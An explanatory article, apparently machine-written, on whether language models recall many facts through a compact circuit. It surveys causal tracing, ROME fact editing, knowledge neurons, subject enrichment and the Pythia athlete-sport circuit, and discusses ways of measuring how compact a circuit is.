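# Whether factual recall across many facts has a compact circuit

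## Facts, circuits and what "compact" could mean

In factual recall, a language model completes a prompt using knowledge stored in its weights, because the prompt does not contain the answer. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) treats this as the most basic case of a model storing and retrieving knowledge, and uses prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". A fact in this sense has three parts: a subject (Michael Jordan), a relation (plays the sport of) and an attribute (basketball). The prompt gives the subject and the relation, and the model must produce the attribute.

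Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to describe the internal computations of neural networks in terms people can follow. Researchers first located single facts inside models, then looked for one general mechanism that recalls many facts. Whether such a mechanism is compact depends a good deal on what one counts.

### One prompt through a transformer

Take the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model first cuts the text into tokens, pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, which are often whole words. "Michael" and "Jordan" are separate tokens. For each token the model looks up an embedding, a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and this vector starts the residual stream at that position: a running vector to which every layer adds its output. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set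 out the arithmetic. Leaving aside some rescaling, a layer turns the vector x at one position into a new one in two additions:

x_mid = x + (sum of the outputs of the layer's attention heads)

x_new = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

An attention head computes a set of weights over the current position and all earlier ones, takes the weighted sum of the vectors it finds there, passes the result through a matrix and adds it to the current position. Heads are the only components that move information from one token to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, the feed-forward part of the layer) transforms the vector at one position without looking at any other:

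MLP(x) = g(x · W_in) · W_out

Each column of the matrix W_in acts as a pattern detector. The function g turns the strength of the match into the activation of one neuron. The neuron then adds a fixed output vector, a row of W_out, scaled by that activation. Some researchers therefore read an MLP as a key-value memory, with the columns of W_in as keys and the rows of W_out as values.

At the last position, the token "of", the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get a score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. Because the final vector is the sum of everything the components added, one can split the logit of "basketball" into the amounts that each head and each MLP contributed directly. This method is called direct logit attribution.

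To complete the prompt, the model has to combine "Michael" and "Jordan", because thousands of people are named Michael and Jordan is also a country. It also has to connect the pair with basketball and move the result to "of", four tokens later. On the usual account, early layers collect a subject's attributes at its last token (subject enrichment), and later layers move the requested attribute to the end of the prompt (attribute extraction). However, Chughtai and colleagues found several separate mechanisms whose outputs are added together.

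In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced this same prompt through an 18-layer model, which gave "basketball" a probability of 65%. They replaced the MLPs with a more interpretable substitute, built from units called features that each respond to a narrow range of inputs, and graphed which features influenced which. The graph showed two main paths. One started from "plays" and "sport" and raised the logits of sports in general, including football. The other started from "Michael Jordan" and raised the logit of basketball while lowering that of football. Suppressing the features at the start of either path had a large effect on the final logit but a much smaller one on the other path's features, as expected if the two paths run in parallel.

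### Circuits and the tests for them

A description like that one identifies a circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) give the standard definition in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They represent the model as a graph whose nodes are components (a single attention head or MLP layer) and whose edges are the direct paths between them. A circuit is a subgraph that preserves the model's behaviour on some task when everything outside it is ablated.

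Ablating a component means replacing its output with zeros or with its average output over many prompts. Activation patching instead substitutes the component's output from a different prompt. For example, one might run the model on "Fact: Babe Ruth plays the sport of", record what a certain MLP adds at "Ruth", and paste that vector in at "Jordan" during the Michael Jordan run. If "baseball" becomes more likely relative to "basketball", the MLP carries information that affects the answer. Both tests can mislead. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros can push later layers into states that never occur on real text, and that later components sometimes compensate for a damaged one, so a small effect is weak evidence that a component does nothing.

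Faithfulness puts a number on how much of the behaviour a circuit keeps. The formula that Rai and colleagues use is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where G is the full model, C the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ the model with the circuit ablated as well. The measure m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Suppose the full model scores basketball 4 points above baseball, so m(G) = 4. With every component patched from the Babe Ruth run the model prefers baseball by 1 point, so m(∅) = −1. A circuit that keeps basketball 3 points ahead then has a faithfulness of (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8. The score can leave the range from 0 to 1. A circuit with m(C) = 4.5 gets 1.1, because the ablation happened to remove components that were working against the right answer, and one with m(C) = −1.5 gets −0.1, which is worse than no circuit at all.

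Ablation and patching test what a component does, whereas a linear probe tests what information an activation contains. Researchers train the probe, a linear classifier, to predict a property such as the athlete's sport from the residual stream at "Jordan". High accuracy on athletes the probe has not seen suggests that the activation contains this information in an easily readable form. It does not establish that the model uses the information, and a probe with enough training data may partly have learned the task by itself.

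The remaining term is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If it holds, a single neuron responds to several unrelated things and a single feature is spread over many neurons. This would make a compact circuit for recall harder to find, because using one neuron for Michael Jordan and another for Babe Ruth is only one way to store the facts, and it takes more neurons than necessary.

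### Three measures of compactness

Component count, the number of heads, MLP layers or edges in a circuit, is the measure closest to everyday circuit research. The count depends on the faithfulness a researcher requires and the unit counted. The usual procedure ranks edges by importance and keeps the fewest that reach a faithfulness target, generally 80% or more. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how the model Pythia 2.8B recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes and narrowed the lookup down to five MLP layers. Depending on the unit, the count is five layers or about 50,000 neurons.

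Parameter count is the number of weights the computation needs. It can be very large even when the component count is small, because each neuron has an input weight and an output weight for every dimension of the residual stream. In a model with a 2,000-dimensional residual stream, 50,000 neurons would have 200 million weights.

Explanation length is the number of words or rules needed to describe the computation well enough for a reader to predict its output. It can differ greatly from component count, as the Michael Jordan graph shows. By default, Ameisen and colleagues prune their graphs to about a tenth of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth, and a pruned graph for one prompt still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Yet their account of two parallel paths fits in two sentences, because they group features by hand and put what they describe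 as a complex set of mechanisms at the token "Jordan" into a single box. The lookup happens inside that box, so the short explanation is a fair account of how the answer is assembled but doesn't explain how the model gets from a name to a sport.

A printed telephone directory shows the difference between these measures more clearly. A directory of 100,000 subscribers with seven-digit numbers is a single component, and the rule for using it is short: find the name in alphabetical order and read the number beside it. But it contains 700,000 digits, which can't be compressed if the telephone company assigned the numbers at random. Whether the directory is compact therefore depends on whether we count components, the length of the rule, or the amount of stored information. The same goes for a recall circuit, and some of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from people using different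 measures.

Neural networks may be harder to describe than the comparison with a directory suggests. A directory is in alphabetical order because people have to use it, and that order makes the one-sentence rule possible. Training puts no similar pressure on a network, so it may contain a table with no index that a person could follow. In that case, even the instructions for using the table would be long.

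### A rule and a table

Models can do some tasks without a lookup table. For example, if token B follows token A in a sequence and A appears again later, a model tends to predict B. The rule is to find the earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it. This works even for words the model never saw side by side in training, so the mechanism doesn't need to store anything extra to handle more sequences.

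Rai and colleagues found some evidence that real models handle the task this way. They built three surface variants of it, found a circuit for each separately, and tested whether the circuit from one variant stayed faithful on another. Across three models, all nine pairs passed in both directions, compared with only 43 of 136 pairs over all four tasks in the study. Three variants is a small sample, and none of the four tasks was factual recall, but the result is consistent with a single mechanism that works the same way whichever tokens it copies.

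Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) measured growth directly in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around to zero at 113. They gave some networks training examples with random labels, so that those networks could only memorise. They trained others on large sets of correct sums so that they would learn the general method, and checked that more than 95% of the output came from the known trigonometric algorithm for the task. They then measured the parameter norm (the length of the vector of all weights) needed to produce a logit of a given size. The required norm rose with the number of training examples in the memorising networks but stayed flat in the generalising ones.

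If a network already predicts a new example correctly, training on that example should change its weights little. If it predicts the example wrongly, the weights have to accommodate one more item. The experiments measured parameter norm, not the number of parameters, and results varied a lot between random seeds, so they show only a general tendency in a toy setting. The theory also predicts that with very few examples, a lookup table needs a smaller parameter norm than a general rule, and at the extremes some memorising networks did have smaller norms than generalising ones. Finding a small circuit on a handful of facts is therefore weak evidence about whether the model has a rule.

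Recall of athletes' sports looks much more like the random labels. Google DeepMind's team calls a task pure memorisation if the examples already seen give no help with new ones beyond the base rates of the answers. For example, knowing LeBron James's team does not help predict Donovan Mitchell's. The researchers argue from this definition that a pure lookup has no explanation shorter than the table. A normal circuit explanation breaks a computation into steps whose intermediate results mean something, such as "there is a vertical edge on the left" in an image classifier. These intermediate features have to be shared by many examples and relevant to the answer, and in pure memorisation no feature is both. "The first name is George" applies to many athletes but does not help with the answer, while "this is Michael Jordan" helps but applies to only one. A neuron in the middle of the lookup can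 then only represent something like 3 × (is LeBron James) + 1 × (is Aaron Judge) + …, which is a column of a table, and the network's output is a sum of such columns.

The argument holds for tasks that fit the definition, but it concerns what an explanation could look like and is not an experimental finding. The team also acknowledges two gaps. First, the columns might still have some overall organisation, such as a large vote among weak, independent classifiers, even if no single column means anything. Second, few real tasks are pure memorisation. English plurals mostly follow a rule, add "s", with memorised exceptions like "children". Recalling an athlete's sport relies mostly on memorisation. The last token of a name predicts the sport somewhat better than chance, and the name's cultural origin may help too, but these clues are nowhere near enough to answer reliably. Google DeepMind calls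 the mixed case memorisation with rules of thumb. In directory terms, if every number in one village starts with the same three digits, the printer can state those digits once at the top of the page but must still list the other four for each number.

So a model that recalls facts presumably contains some of each. Suppose training adds a thousand more basketball players. The heads that carry a sport from a name to the end of the prompt could work as before, because they do the same thing for every player, but the weights that tie each name to its sport would have to change to store a thousand new arbitrary pairings. Adding a new relation, such as the university a player attended, might burden different parts again. The useful way to ask about compactness is therefore to ask which parts of the mechanism must grow when facts are added and which stay the same.

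## Locating a single fact with causal tracing

Researchers needed to find where a model stores a single fact before they could learn which parts must grow when it stores more. They started with the MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters.

### Keys, values and knowledge neurons

If an MLP is a key-value memory, each neuron is one entry, with its input weights as the key and its output weights as the value. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested this on a 16-layer language model. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 neurons, collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers the passages often shared only a last word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers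 they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each one into a ranking of possible next words and compared the top word with the one that followed the passage that activated the neuron most strongly. The two matched for at most about 3.5% of the neurons in a layer, far above chance (0.0004%) but still low. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, so if the layer is a memory, it works by adding up hundreds of entries. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron in it.

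Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, nevertheless looked for a handful of neurons behind each fact. They used BERT, a model that fills in blanks, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". Their score for a neuron with normal activation w̄ was

Attr = w̄ · ∫₀¹ (∂P(αw̄)/∂w) dα

where P is the probability of the right answer as a function of that neuron's activation w. As defined, this equals P(w̄) − P(0), the probability lost when the neuron goes to zero. They then kept only the neurons that scored highly on most of the differently worded prompts for the same fact, in order to discard those that respond to the wording.

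This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of them on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero cut the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. The count is small partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted a threshold until the average fell between two and five. Setting the neurons to zero also left most of the answer's probability in place, so they are not the whole mechanism. When the researchers rewrote the values of these neurons to change a fact, BERT gave the new answer in only 34.4% of cases.

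### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched the whole model instead of scoring neurons one by one. They worked with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers that predicts the next token. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that runs the same prompt three times. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", with the answer "Seattle", the steps are:

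1. In the clean run, the researchers record the residual stream at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of normal embeddings. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but overwrite the vector at one token and one layer with its clean value. The later layers then compute as usual.

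The total effect is the fall in the probability of "Seattle" from the first run to the second. The indirect effect of the restored vector is the rise from the second run to the third. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows where a clean vector is enough to recover the answer.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, with ten samples of noise for each. The noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from about 27% to about 8%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring late vectors at the last token of the prompt recovered the right answer, as expected, since the model computes its prediction from that position. The new finding was a second site at the last token of the subject, where restoring a single vector at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect.

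They then restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention head outputs. Restoring a single layer's output made almost no difference, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. They also restored a vector while holding the MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers mostly kept it. This suggests that recall depends on the MLPs in between processing the subject's name. The maps for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) looked similar.

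From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs enrich the subject representation and that attention in later layers extracts the attribute. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. This localisation is modest by component count, since a window of ten MLP layers is about a fifth of the model's MLPs.

### Rewriting a fact with ROME

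Causal tracing covers activations, but the facts are in the weights. To test the weights, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one fact by changing one matrix. They treated the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a linear associative memory. The key k is the whole pattern of neuron activations entering W, and the value is the output Wk. Geva and colleagues instead had one key per neuron. *Factual Association* (Kowshik and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes from Bau's lab, gives the basic construction. It multiplies each value v by its transposed key to get a matrix, vkᵀ, and adds these matrices up. If the keys all have length one and are at right angles to each other, multiplying the sum by a key gives exactly the right value. If there are too many keys for all of them to be at right angles, the result is approximate.

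ROME inserts a new pair (k\*, v\*) while disturbing the existing pairs as little as possible in the least-squares sense. With vectors written as columns, the edited matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

- k\* represents the subject. It is the average of the neuron activations at the subject's last token, with 50 short random texts placed before the name.
- v\* represents the new fact. Gradient descent finds an MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
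- C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the existing keys. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text, and it records which neurons tend to be active together.
- Λ is the gap between the value the matrix should return and the one it returns now, divided by a number that makes the correction come out exactly right.

If C is the identity matrix and k\* has length one, the formula reduces to W + (v\* − Wk\*)k\*ᵀ. The edited matrix maps the Space Needle's key, k\*, to exactly v\*. The output for a key at right angles to k\* doesn't change, and the output for a key whose dot product with k\* is 0.5 shifts by half the correction, v\* − Wk\*. Real keys overlap more than this, and the factor C⁻¹ reduces the weight of activation patterns that many subjects share.

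Meng and colleagues used ROME to insert 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. After the edit, the new attribute was more likely than the old one in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the correct attribute was more likely than the inserted one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. For example, after an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it still gave the physicist Robert Millikan's field as astronomy. Edits generalised best at the subject's last token and around layer 18, close to the site that causal tracing had found. The researchers took this as confirmation that the middle-layer MLPs store the facts.

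A successful edit does not show that the old fact was in the matrix. It shows only that the subject has a distinctive key at that point in the model and that adding a vector there can change the answer. Any matrix can be used as W, and the formula guarantees that the edited matrix returns v\* for k\*. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same update to several matrices in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

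### Where tracing and editing disagree

If editing works because it reaches the stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing locates that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tests this on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact and layer, it compares the share of the lost probability that returns when five neighbouring MLP layers are restored with the rewrite score. The rewrite score is how much an edit raises the probability of the false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

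At layer 6, the usual layer for editing GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest tracing effect in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the layers that ROME and a related method normally edit, but the edits still worked.

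One reason for caution is that ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. This left little variation for tracing to predict, so the 94.7% probably reflects mainly the failure at the last layer. But the finding also holds for reworded prompts, where scores had more room to vary. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance in those scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 30.3%. Hase and colleagues also tried tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or making the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the explained variance in rewrite scores by at most 3.2 percentage points.

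An edit may not need to change the old fact. The residual stream adds up contributions from many layers, and Hase and colleagues suggest that a change in one layer can override the contributions of five or ten others. On this view, ROME leaves the model's contribution towards "Seattle" in place and adds a larger one towards "Paris". The erasure experiment does not rule this out, because its edits only minimised the probability of the right answer, and a large contribution towards another answer would also lower that probability.

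Some of the evidence that Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) present in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* fits this picture. They used ROME to make GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada. When the prompt gave the city and asked for the country, the edited model still matched Ottawa with Canada and Rome with Italy. In another edit they replaced "dentist" with "lawyer" as the person to see about a toothache, but the model still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. The first failure is less damaging than it seems, because Meng and colleagues had already reported that GPT stores the two directions separately. The second is more serious, because an edit to the model's knowledge of toothaches should also apply when the prompt says "tooth pain".

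Niu and colleagues also applied Dai's method to grammar. In BERT they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those", about as sharply localised as any fact. Setting such neurons to zero shifted the probabilities but reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which isn't a plural word but often comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons store patterns of which words go together, and that calling this knowledge is at best an oversimplification. The grammar result shows that finding a few influential neurons is weak evidence for a store of facts, because the same search also finds such neurons for grammar.

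None of this makes the tracing maps wrong. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing revealed the importance of the subject's last token, where ROME works best on average. They argue that tracing measures where a forward pass carries information, which is a separate question from where best to intervene. In defense of Meng and colleagues, they conjectured that any middle MLP could hold any fact, so edits should succeed in many layers. Hase and colleagues reach a similar conclusion: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But they find it surprising, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. Both teams cite the same 2021 paper on BERT by Zhao and colleagues, Meng's team for the claim that layers can be swapped with little harm and Hase's for the claim that they can't.

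More recent work has not restored the link between tracing and editing. *CounterMoral* (2026) edits moral judgements in GPT-2 XL using ROME at a software library's default layer, without tracing. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how to identify the edited layer from the rank-one form of the update, which suggests that an edit leaves a pattern in the weights that ordinary training does not. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) attribute the mismatch to the fact that recall needs several separate layers, any of which an edit might disrupt.

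### What an average over facts leaves open

The best-known results of causal tracing are averages over 1,000 facts, and individual facts can differ from them. The decisive token is "Mitsubishi" for "Mitsubishi Electric" and "Windows" for "Windows Media Player", and neither is the last token of the subject. Restoring ten MLP layers at the best common location raised the average probability of the right answer to 15.0%. When Meng and colleagues instead chose the best location for each fact separately, the average was 23.6%. Picking the highest of many noisy values would produce part of that gap by itself, but the gap is also consistent with different facts depending on different layers.

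Even if every fact peaked in the same place, the trace would not show how the model gets from the name to the attribute. Restoring a vector restores everything in it, whichever neurons produced it. The model could use the same ten MLPs to recall facts about Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth, but almost entirely different neurons within them. The small overlap between the knowledge neurons for different facts suggests this, although Dai and colleagues measured it in BERT and at the position of the blank, not at the subject. The average map could look the same whether the model stored a thousand unrelated table entries or applied one rule to a thousand subjects, as long as it did so in the middle MLPs at the subject's last token.

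## How early layers build a representation of the subject

Causal tracing pointed to the vector at the subject's last token. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examined what that vector contains and which components put it there. The study covered GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For each model, it used about 1,200 prompts that the model completes correctly, taken from the dataset Meng's team had built to test editing.

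### Three steps

In the first experiment, Geva and colleagues stopped the last token of the prompt from attending to certain other tokens. They set the attention scores for those tokens to −∞ before the softmax, which makes the attention weights zero. Information blocked in one layer might still get through in a neighbouring layer, so they blocked nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

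Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The 60% figure is somewhat inflated because GPT-style models depend heavily on the first token of a prompt, whatever it is, and the subject often comes first. When the researchers left the connection to the first token open, the largest drop was 40%, but the effect of blocking the relation still peaked in earlier layers than the effect of blocking the subject.

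They also blocked all of the subject's tokens except one. The prediction usually survived if the subject's last token stayed readable, but otherwise it typically lost 50–100% of its probability. Causal tracing also showed that the last token matters.

From these results and the ones below, Geva and colleagues proposed an account of recall in three steps. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", they are:

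1. Early layers add many of Michael Jordan's attributes to the vector at "Jordan" (subject enrichment).
2. Attention carries information about the relation, "plays the sport of", to the last token.
3. Attention in later layers uses that information to pick out "basketball" from the vector at "Jordan" and bring it to the last token (attribute extraction).

Attention at each token covers only that token and earlier ones, so in this prompt the model computes the vector at "Jordan" without access to the words "plays the sport of". If that vector already contains the sport, the model must have added it without using the words that specify which attribute is needed. The first step therefore has to collect many of the subject's attributes.

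### What enrichment adds

To see what a vector in the middle of the model contains, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the matrix that normally turns the final vector into logits and listed the tokens with the highest scores. For the hockey player Mark Messier, the list at layer 25 of GPT-2 XL starts with "Jr", "Sr" and "era". By layer 35 it includes "Hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers".

They turned this observation into a measure, the attributes rate, which is the share of a vector's top 50 tokens that appear in a set of candidate attributes for the subject. To build each set, they retrieved 100 Wikipedia paragraphs with a search algorithm and kept those that contain the subject's exact name, between 50 and 60 on average. They then split these paragraphs into tokens and removed duplicates, common words and tokens shorter than three characters, which left about 1,100 candidates per subject.

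The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so 50 tokens picked at random would have a rate of roughly 2%. At the subject's last token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at the other positions tested. The token embeddings do not fully explain this result. Averaging the subject's token embeddings gave a rate of 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. Using only the best single token of each subject gave average rates of 19.3% in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J.

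A candidate attribute is any uncommon word that occurs in text about the subject, so the attributes rate measures whether tokens are related to the subject, not whether they are correct. GPT-2 XL's top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The requested attribute is often much further down the list. When a later attention layer extracted the right answer, that answer had an average rank of about 1,000 in the subject's vector. A few answers ranked very far down could account for much of this average, and a token's rank understates what a vector contains if the model stores the attribute in a different direction from the one that raises the token's logit. Still, a high attributes rate is better evidence that the vector has the right topic than that it has the particular fact. The projection is also least accurate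 in early layers, which could exaggerate the rise in the rate. Geva and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole rise, since the rate keeps increasing in the last few layers, where the projection is more accurate.

To find which components enrich the subject's representation, they next set the outputs of ten consecutive MLPs to zero at the subject's last token and measured the attributes rate at layer 40. Removing the early MLPs reduced this rate by about 88% on average, while removing attention in the same way reduced it by less than 30%. GPT-J showed a similar pattern. Some of the 88% drop may come from the general disruption of zeroing ten layers in a row, so the difference between MLPs and attention is more informative than either number alone.

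Geva and colleagues found some neurons in the MLPs whose output vectors promote words related to the subject. For the hockey player Brett Hull, one neuron in layer 4 adds a vector that promotes "Hockey", "NHL", "ESPN" and "League". A neuron like this is presumably useful for representing many athletes. However, they found these examples by hand and did not measure how common such neurons are.

The last enrichment experiment tested whether the model needs the enriched subject vector to give its answer. Geva and colleagues measured the extraction rate, which is the share of prompts where the model's final answer is the top-scoring token for a vector that some attention layer adds to the last token. In GPT-2 XL, this rate was 68.2%. They then gave the attention in every later layer the subject's vectors from an early layer, as if enrichment had stopped there, and the rate fell by up to 50%.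 Doing the same to the other tokens had less effect, provided they had passed through one layer. The rate was only 5% with their raw embeddings, but 59% with their vectors after one layer. The relation's words therefore seem to be ready almost at once, while the subject takes longer.

A good part of the extraction also still worked without full enrichment. Some attributes may already be available in the first layers or in the subject's name, and later attention heads may supply some of the association. So enrichment helps in many cases, but the experiment doesn't show that every fact depends on it.

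These results point to the early MLPs at one token. They don't show how many of those MLPs a fact needs, because each knockout removed about a fifth of the model's layers. Finding a smaller set of components required a narrower task.

### A simplified circuit for athletes

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of five posts from Google DeepMind, examines how the 32-layer model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. The study used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Every prompt started with an example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", because the model did much better with one. The researchers chose golf so that the example would not favour any of the three sports.

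They kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Keeping every athlete with a correct answer would also include lucky guesses. If the model picked at random among the three sports for 1,000 athletes whose sport it had not learned, about 333 answers would be correct by chance. The 50% threshold removes many of these, but perhaps not all.

Google DeepMind simplified the circuit from the output end. One attention head, head 20 in layer 16, mostly reads from the final token of the athlete's name and passes on the sport. Multiplying this head's weights by the output vectors for "baseball", "basketball" and "football" gives a linear probe that needs no training data. The researchers applied the probe to the vector entering layer 16 at the final token of the name and ignored everything after it. The probe identified the right sport for 98% of the athletes.

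With a probe in place, they could ask how early the sport becomes readable. Accuracy was already about 90% after layer 6 and levelled off around layer 8. They then removed parts of the model below the probe:

- They deleted the rest of the prompt and gave the model only a start token and the athlete's name. This tests whether the model looks up the sport because the Tiger Woods example hints at it. Accuracy dropped only a little, so the model mostly retrieves the sport from the name alone.
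- They replaced the output of every attention layer from layer 2 onwards with its average. This too had only a slight effect, whereas ablating attention layer 0 or 1 was catastrophic.
- They replaced the output of MLP 1 with its average, which cost about four percentage points.

| What remains below the probe | Accuracy after layer 6 | Accuracy after layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, with the full prompt | about 90% | 98% |
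| Name only, no attention from layer 2 onwards | 85% | 94% |
| The same, and no MLP 1 | 81% | 90% |

In what remains, attention layers 0 and 1 combine the tokens of the name at its last token. MLPs 2 to 6 then turn the result into a vector from which the probe can read the sport. Since no attention is left in this MLP stage, it is an ordinary five-layer feed-forward network in which each layer adds its output to a running total.

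For athletes whose names have two tokens, Google DeepMind could simplify the first part to a sum. In Pythia, the attention and the MLP of a layer run in parallel on the same input. MLP 0 therefore sees only the embedding of the current token, and its output amounts to a second embedding table. If every head in layers 0 and 1 also uses its average attention weights instead of computing them for each name, the vector that enters the lookup is

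x = f(Michael) + l(Jordan) + b

Here l(Jordan) is the embedding of "Jordan" plus the output of MLP 0 for that token. The vector f(Michael) is what the heads in the first two layers copy from "Michael", and b is a constant that comes from the start token. Both f and l are lookup tables with one entry per vocabulary token. Because f and l put their vectors in different parts of the space, the model can distinguish the first name Duncan from the surname Duncan. Fixing the attention weights in this way had little effect on accuracy beyond the effect of removing MLP 1.

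The sum contains both parts of the name but gives a linear probe no way to recognise the combination. A probe with weights w scores basketball as w·f(Michael) + w·l(Jordan) + w·b, which is one number for the first name plus one for the surname plus a constant. It follows that

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

If a linear score is high for both real basketball players, it must also be high for at least one of the swapped names. Telling the real names from the swapped ones therefore requires a nonlinear step, which only the MLPs can provide in this circuit. The team concentrated on MLPs 2 to 6 for this reason, but largely failed to explain how these layers turn the pair of names into a sport.

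### How many components the athlete circuit has

The circuit looks small, with two layers of attention, MLP 0, five more MLPs and a head to read the result. But stopping at MLP 6 was partly a choice. Google DeepMind says it could have stopped at almost any layer from 4 to 15, since accuracy kept rising with each layer added, and that it chose a point where the gains were shrinking. MLPs 8, 11 and 13 also contribute noticeably to what head 20 in layer 16 reads. The researchers hypothesize that these later MLPs amplify a sport that earlier ones have already found. If so, they aren't needed to identify the sport, but a circuit that has to reproduce the model's logits would still include them.

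*Sports players official*, in the documentation for the auto_circuit software, specifies an exact circuit. Its version for three-token names includes every attention head in layers 0 and 1, MLPs 0 to 15 at the last name token, head 20 in layer 16 and five other heads in later layers. The documentation describes the exact set of edges as somewhat ambiguous because the original study concentrated on probing. This version therefore has 16 MLPs while the simplified circuit has six, and both are reasonable descriptions of the same research.

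Unlike a circuit found for a single prompt, each version also covers many athletes, although the auto_circuit version covers only three-token names. Each version uses the same layers for every name it covers, so in Pythia the number of layer-level components stays fixed as the number of facts varies, at least within this range and for this relation. Different athletes may still depend on different neurons within the five MLPs.

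### Multi-token embeddings

Nanda and colleagues describe the result of the lookup as a multi-token embedding. The embedding of a single token may have useful directions, such as one for whether the token starts with a space. Similarly, the early layers seem to assign a vector to "Michael Jordan" as a whole, with directions for attributes such as playing basketball. Projecting the vector onto the direction for an attribute gives that attribute, as the probe does for sport.

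The comparison is imperfect because a token table needs only about 50,000 entries, one for each token in the vocabulary, whereas there are vastly more possible token sequences. The researchers avoid this problem by considering only the names of entities the model knows. Names also vary in length. "Michael Jordan" has two tokens and "Queen Elizabeth II" three, so the model has to combine the right number of them. It may finish combining them before the last token. For some athletes, head 20 in layer 16 attends to the second-to-last token of the name, and Google DeepMind guesses that the first few tokens were enough to identify them.

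The multi-token embedding account fits the enrichment experiments well. Both studies find that MLPs at the end of the name contribute most to the subject's representation, and that the resulting vector carries information about the subject that later layers can use. Google DeepMind's evidence is more precise about one attribute, because its probe tests for the athlete's actual sport and not just words related to it. Geva and colleagues covered a much wider range of subjects and relations. *Fact Finding* presents the general version of the account as an extrapolation from athletes, and predicts that more complex recall, such as answering multi-step questions, will work differently.

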